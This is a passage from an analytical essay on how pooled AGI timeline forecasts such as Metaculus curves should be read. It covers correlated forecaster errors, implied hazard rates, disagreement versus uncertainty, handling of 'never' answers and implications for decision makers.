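The published quartiles are different from a *confidence interval* for the median. Such an interval describes how much the median might change if different people of the same kind had answered. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee calculated such intervals for their survey at three AI conferences in 2018. They used *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents, here 10,000 times, and recomputing the group's forecast for each sample.

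For Metaculus, a rough estimate uses the recency weights and assumes that forecasters' errors are independent and typically 30 percentage points. The crowd's probability then has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4.5 points either way. The October 2026 curve rose by about 9.5 points a year just before the median and 4.2 points a year just after it, so the interval for the median would run from about May 2030 to December 2031. That is 19 months, compared with eight and a half years between the quartiles. A larger crowd would narrow this interval, but not the gap between the quartiles if the new members were as uncertain and as divided as the old ones.

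The published quartiles also don't show where the middle half of the individual medians lies. If everyone submitted the same curve, the medians would all fall on one day, but the quartiles could still be decades apart. In the three-forecaster example, the pool's quartiles are 3.9 and 44.4 years away. Anna's median is 3.5 years away and Carla's is 69.3, so only one of the three medians lies between them.

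Metaculus could show how much forecasters disagree by publishing the quartiles of their individual medians next to those of the pooled curve. Vansteenberghe takes a similar approach, computing each statistic separately for each forecaster's distribution before averaging the results.

### Why 1,800 forecasters are not 1,800 independent ones

The confidence interval above assumed that forecasters' errors are independent. But forecasters of AGI mostly rely on the same evidence, so many of them will be wrong in the same direction.

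Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

A larger crowd averages out forecasters' independent errors but not the errors they share. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and a correlation of 0.3, the average of 1,800 forecasts has a standard error of 5.5 years. If the errors were independent, it would be about three months.

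Equivalently, a crowd of n forecasters does as well as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. The table gives this number for 1,800 equally weighted forecasters and for 164, the effective sample size after Metaculus weights forecasts by recency.

| Correlation between errors | 164 forecasters are worth | 1,800 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 1,800 |
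| 0.01 | 62 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect, removes most of the benefit of a large crowd. At 0.3, it makes no difference whether the platform counts everyone equally or favours the newest forecasts.

The spread among forecasts also doesn't show errors that the forecasters share. The variance of the individual forecasts is about σ²(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of each forecaster's error and ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors. With σ at 10 years and ρ at 0.3, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 8.4 years. They would be equally spread out if σ were 26.5 years and ρ were 0.9, but the crowd's average would then typically be wrong by 25 years instead of 5.5. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the shared error, because every new sample comes from people who have it.

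To estimate the correlation between forecasters' errors, researchers would need many resolved questions on which the same people had forecast similar events, and no such record exists for AGI. Giving some forecasters more weight than others may not help either. Krüger notes that equal weights already minimise the squared error of the average if the errors are zero on average and have equal variances and equal correlations.

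It helps to add a forecaster whose errors are independent of the crowd's. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, one such person, if as accurate as a typical member, should get 23% of the total weight. Including that person would cut the standard error from 5.5 to 4.8 years, while another 1,800 people like those already in the crowd would barely reduce it. In practice, it is hard to know whose errors are independent. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that it would be ideal to combine everything the forecasters know instead of their conclusions. But people often can't say what their conclusions are based on, so platforms combine what they can collect.

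### Reading the hazard rates in a published curve

A published curve also implies a hazard rate for each stretch of the calendar, and these rates can hint at the mix of views behind it. If the crowd gives the event a probability F(s) by date *s* and F(t) by a later date *t*, the average hazard rate between them is

ln{[1 − F(s)] / [1 − F(t)]} / (t − s).

In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of general AI by 28 November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with a 1.4% chance that it would not arrive by the end of 2199. Over the 9.4 years from July 2032 to December 2041, the chance that it has not happened yet falls from 50% to 25%, so the hazard rate is ln(0.50/0.25)/9.4, or about 7% a year. The table shows the same calculation for each period and for four other copies of the question, from December 2024, February 2025, June 2026 and October 2026.

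| Copy from | Until the 25% date | 25% date to median | Median to 75% date | 75% date to end of 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11% | 9% | 6% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 17% | 12% | 9% | 1.7% |
| August 2025 | 12% | 9% | 7% | 1.8% |
| June 2026 | 10% | 10% | 8% | not recorded |
| October 2026 | 20% | 15% | 12% | not recorded |

The newest copy of the forecast implies that general AI has roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving in each of the next few years, if it hasn't arrived already. The June 2026 copy implied a yearly chance about half as large, and almost constant until the early 2030s.

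In every copy, the rate eventually falls. Someone might conclude that the crowd sees a window of opportunity that closes in the 2030s, for example because investment in AI will dry up. But a falling rate can appear even if no forecaster expects one. Anna, Ben and Carla each assume a constant rate, and their linear pool has these rates:

| Years from now | Pool's hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% |
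| 5 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1.5% |

At the start, the pool's rate is the average of 20%, 5% and 1%. Anna's probability is used up first, because she expects the breakthrough soon. After 20 years, almost all the remaining probability belongs to Ben and Carla, and after 50 years most of it is Carla's. Mixing fast and slow views therefore produces a falling hazard. Other features of a pooled curve can mislead in the same way. Vansteenberghe shows that averaging two forecasts that lean towards high values can produce one that leans towards low values.

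The same pattern could have other causes. A single forecaster who is unsure which rate is right may mix fast and slow scenarios. Laplace's rule does this automatically. Counting from 2012, it gives a 6% chance of AGI in the first year from 2026, but 3% in a year that begins after another 14 years of failure. Some forecasters may also expect progress to slow. Outdated forecasts can make the rate until the 25% date too high. If 5% of the probability in October 2026 lay on dates that had already passed, that rate would be 17% instead of 20%.

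Fourth, forecasters may not think much about the tails. *Metaculus and medians* suggests that forecasters in 2022 probably set the middle of their distributions carefully but paid very little attention to the tails, which the software's curve filled in. The same may well be true of a date question that runs to 2199.

The last column of the table is especially doubtful because it averages over about 160 years. If the August 2025 rate of 7% had continued after 2041, only about 0.0002% of the probability would remain at the end of 2199. The published figure is 1.4%, which may come from a few people who put much of their probability on "never", while everyone else expects AGI well before 2100. In that case, the average rate of 1.8% a year would not match any forecaster's view of any decade.

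Individual forecasts would show which explanation is right, but Metaculus publishes only the pooled curve. In the 2018 conference survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single AI system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answers were 30 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. These imply hazard rates of 0.4%, then 2.9%, then 3.2% a year, so the typical respondent seems to have expected the rate to rise. This suggests that Metaculus's falling rate is more likely to come from disagreement among forecasters than from a shared belief that the chances will decline. But the evidence is weak, because the survey is eight years old and covered a harder event, and the three medians may come from different people.

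### Does disagreement show how uncertain people are?

Economists have often used disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty, because many surveys ask only for a single number. Surveys that ask for whole distributions make it possible to test this practice. Ploenzke, Rich and Tracy (2015), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found little evidence that disagreement and uncertainty are closely related and recommended measuring uncertainty directly.

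Rich and Tracy studied the European Central Bank's survey and found the relationship between disagreement and uncertainty too weak to matter, in calm and volatile periods alike. Uncertainty depended mostly on the respondent, since some people consistently gave wider ranges than others. Disagreement depended more on the date of the survey. In another paper on the same survey, they report that forecasters' performance was more reliably related to disagreement than to uncertainty, and that more disagreement went with worse forecasts.

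Binder, McElroy and Sheng also found, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, that forecasters' uncertainty one and two years ahead almost perfectly predicted their uncertainty five years ahead, while disagreement followed a much less regular pattern. The width of a person's forecast may therefore reflect that person's habits as much as the question. On a site where newcomers' forecasts carry much of the weight, the quartiles could widen or narrow because people with different habits have arrived.

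However, forecasters' average individual variance and their disagreement can move together when a large shock affects both. Vansteenberghe's data run to 2026 and include the surge in inflation after 2021, which the earlier studies could not cover. He finds that both rise steeply when forecasters expect inflation above the bank's 2% target. For each additional percentage point, individual variance rises by about 0.86 squared points and disagreement by about 1.03. The exact sizes are doubtful because in 2022 and 2023 many forecasters put probability in the survey's highest category, which had no upper limit.

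*The Role of Macroeconomic and Policy Uncertainty in Density Forecast Dispersion* studied American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1992 to 2016. Forecasters disagreed more when the economy was more uncertain, especially in their longer-range forecasts, but their disagreement was unrelated to how uncertain they said they were. Disagreement may therefore be a sign of an unpredictable world even when individual forecasters don't widen their own ranges.

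*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* offers an explanation that fits most of these results. It shows that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected size of future shocks that affect all forecasts alike. Disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty only if those shocks are small, which depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. An earlier version of the Knüppel and Krüger paper similarly found conditions under which disagreement gives no information about the size of later errors. AGI forecasts look far ahead, and conditions are unstable. A new training method or a war over Taiwan would make nearly all current forecasts wrong together, and the present disagreement doesn't include that risk. The two teams that ranked Covid policies similarly also greatly underestimated deaths, so agreement doesn't rule out a large shared error.

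### Does discussion bring forecasters together?

If people disagree because they know different facts, sharing those facts should bring their forecasts closer together. In the 2022 tournament, dates for advanced AI converged among the superforecasters but not among the AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk, in which 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, even after long discussion. These people were chosen because they disagreed, so a typical crowd might be easier to persuade. Still, the gap probably didn't come mainly from facts that one side had missed.

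Disagreement that remains after forecasters discuss a question probably reflects different starting assumptions, such as which reference class to use. If disagreement shrinks because forecasters learn from each other's evidence, their individual errors should get smaller, but if they only copy each other's numbers, their errors become more correlated instead.

### Answers of "never"

The spread also depends on what researchers do with people who think the event will never happen. In the 2018 conference survey, 15 of the 164 people who completed it gave at least one answer that amounted to "never". The survey let people enter any number of years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated anything above 5,000 as "never". They could not fit a curve to these answers, so they left those answers out of the analysis of that question.

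The number who answered "never" depended on the scenario. All 15 did so for AI that can do 99% of paid tasks, whether with one system or many. For 90% of tasks, eight answered "never" for a single system and six for a collection of systems. Only five thought AI would never be able to do half of all paid tasks. Most of the 15 therefore rejected only the most demanding scenarios, and may have had in mind a few tasks that seem to require a human.

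Leaving out these 15 answers can make the median earlier. For 99% of tasks, the median answer was 50 years. That is the 75th of 149 dates. If the 15 people are counted as later than everyone else, the median falls between the 82nd and 83rd of 164 answers. The size of the shift depends on the other answers. If they followed a lognormal curve with the middle half between 29 and 86 years, the median would move from 50 to about 56 years. If many people had answered exactly 50, a popular round number, it might not move at all.

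In a linear pool, if a share *v* of the weight goes to people certain that the event will never happen, and the others' pooled probability that it will happen by date *t* is *F*(*t*), the whole crowd's probability is (1 − *v*) × *F*(*t*). With *v* at 9%, the crowd reaches 50% only when the others reach about 55%. With *v* above 50%, the crowd has no median date because its probability never reaches 50%.

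Suppose that a fourth forecaster, Dora, joins Anna, Ben and Carla and says that the breakthrough is impossible.

| | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora left out | 3.9 years | 12.5 years | 44.4 years |
| Dora included | 5.8 years | 28.3 years | none |

One of the four forecasters expects the breakthrough never to happen. Including her more than doubles the median wait and leaves the upper quartile without a date. Excluding her is justified only if the result is described as conditional on the breakthrough happening.

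Metaculus includes the view that AGI will never arrive in the share of probability beyond 2199, which was 2.7% in December 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 1.4% in August 2025. The decline is too small to mean much. With about 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest one has 1.2% of the weight, so a single new forecaster who answered "never" could raise the figure from 1.4% to 2.6%. People who think AGI is impossible probably have little interest in forecasting its date, so the share may understate how common their view is.

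Some people come close to saying "never." In the comments on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one person put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. In a linear pool, raising that forecast to 1% would change the crowd's probability by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, even if it came from the newest forecaster.

### What the spread tells a decision maker

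Someone who has to act before the question resolves doesn't always need to know which forecaster is right. Suppose preparing for a breakthrough within ten years costs a certain amount and would prevent a larger loss if the breakthrough comes. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the breakthrough is higher than the cost divided by the loss.

If preparing costs 5% of the loss, Anna, Ben and Carla all favour it, since even Carla gives a 10% chance. Their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If preparing costs 30% of the loss, Anna and Ben favour it and Carla is against it. Their average of 45% is still above the threshold, but the decision now depends on how much weight each of them gets. A decision maker should therefore look for the individual probabilities on either side of the threshold, which a published median and quartiles don't provide.

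The two kinds of spread also have different implications for waiting. The pooled forecast gives a 45% chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years. If all three forecasters had shared a single constant hazard rate and five years passed without a breakthrough, the chance for the following ten years would still be 45%, and they would have learned nothing by waiting. But because they disagreed, five years without a breakthrough are evidence against Anna's forecast, and a decision maker who updates the pooled curve would lower the chance to 34%. Waiting can therefore be useful when forecasters disagree about the rate, provided that it wouldn't do too much harm if Anna turns out to be right. She gives a 63% chance that the breakthrough comes during those five years, while Carla gives 5%.

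For slow preparations, the early part of the curve matters more than the median. Metaculus's curve from October 2026 gives about a 31% chance of general AI within two years. A government that needs two years to write and pass a law would run roughly that risk of being late even if it started immediately, and a much higher risk if it waited until the median date was near. On the same curve, a law or investment that makes sense only if general AI arrives by October 2036 has a one-in-four chance of being premature.
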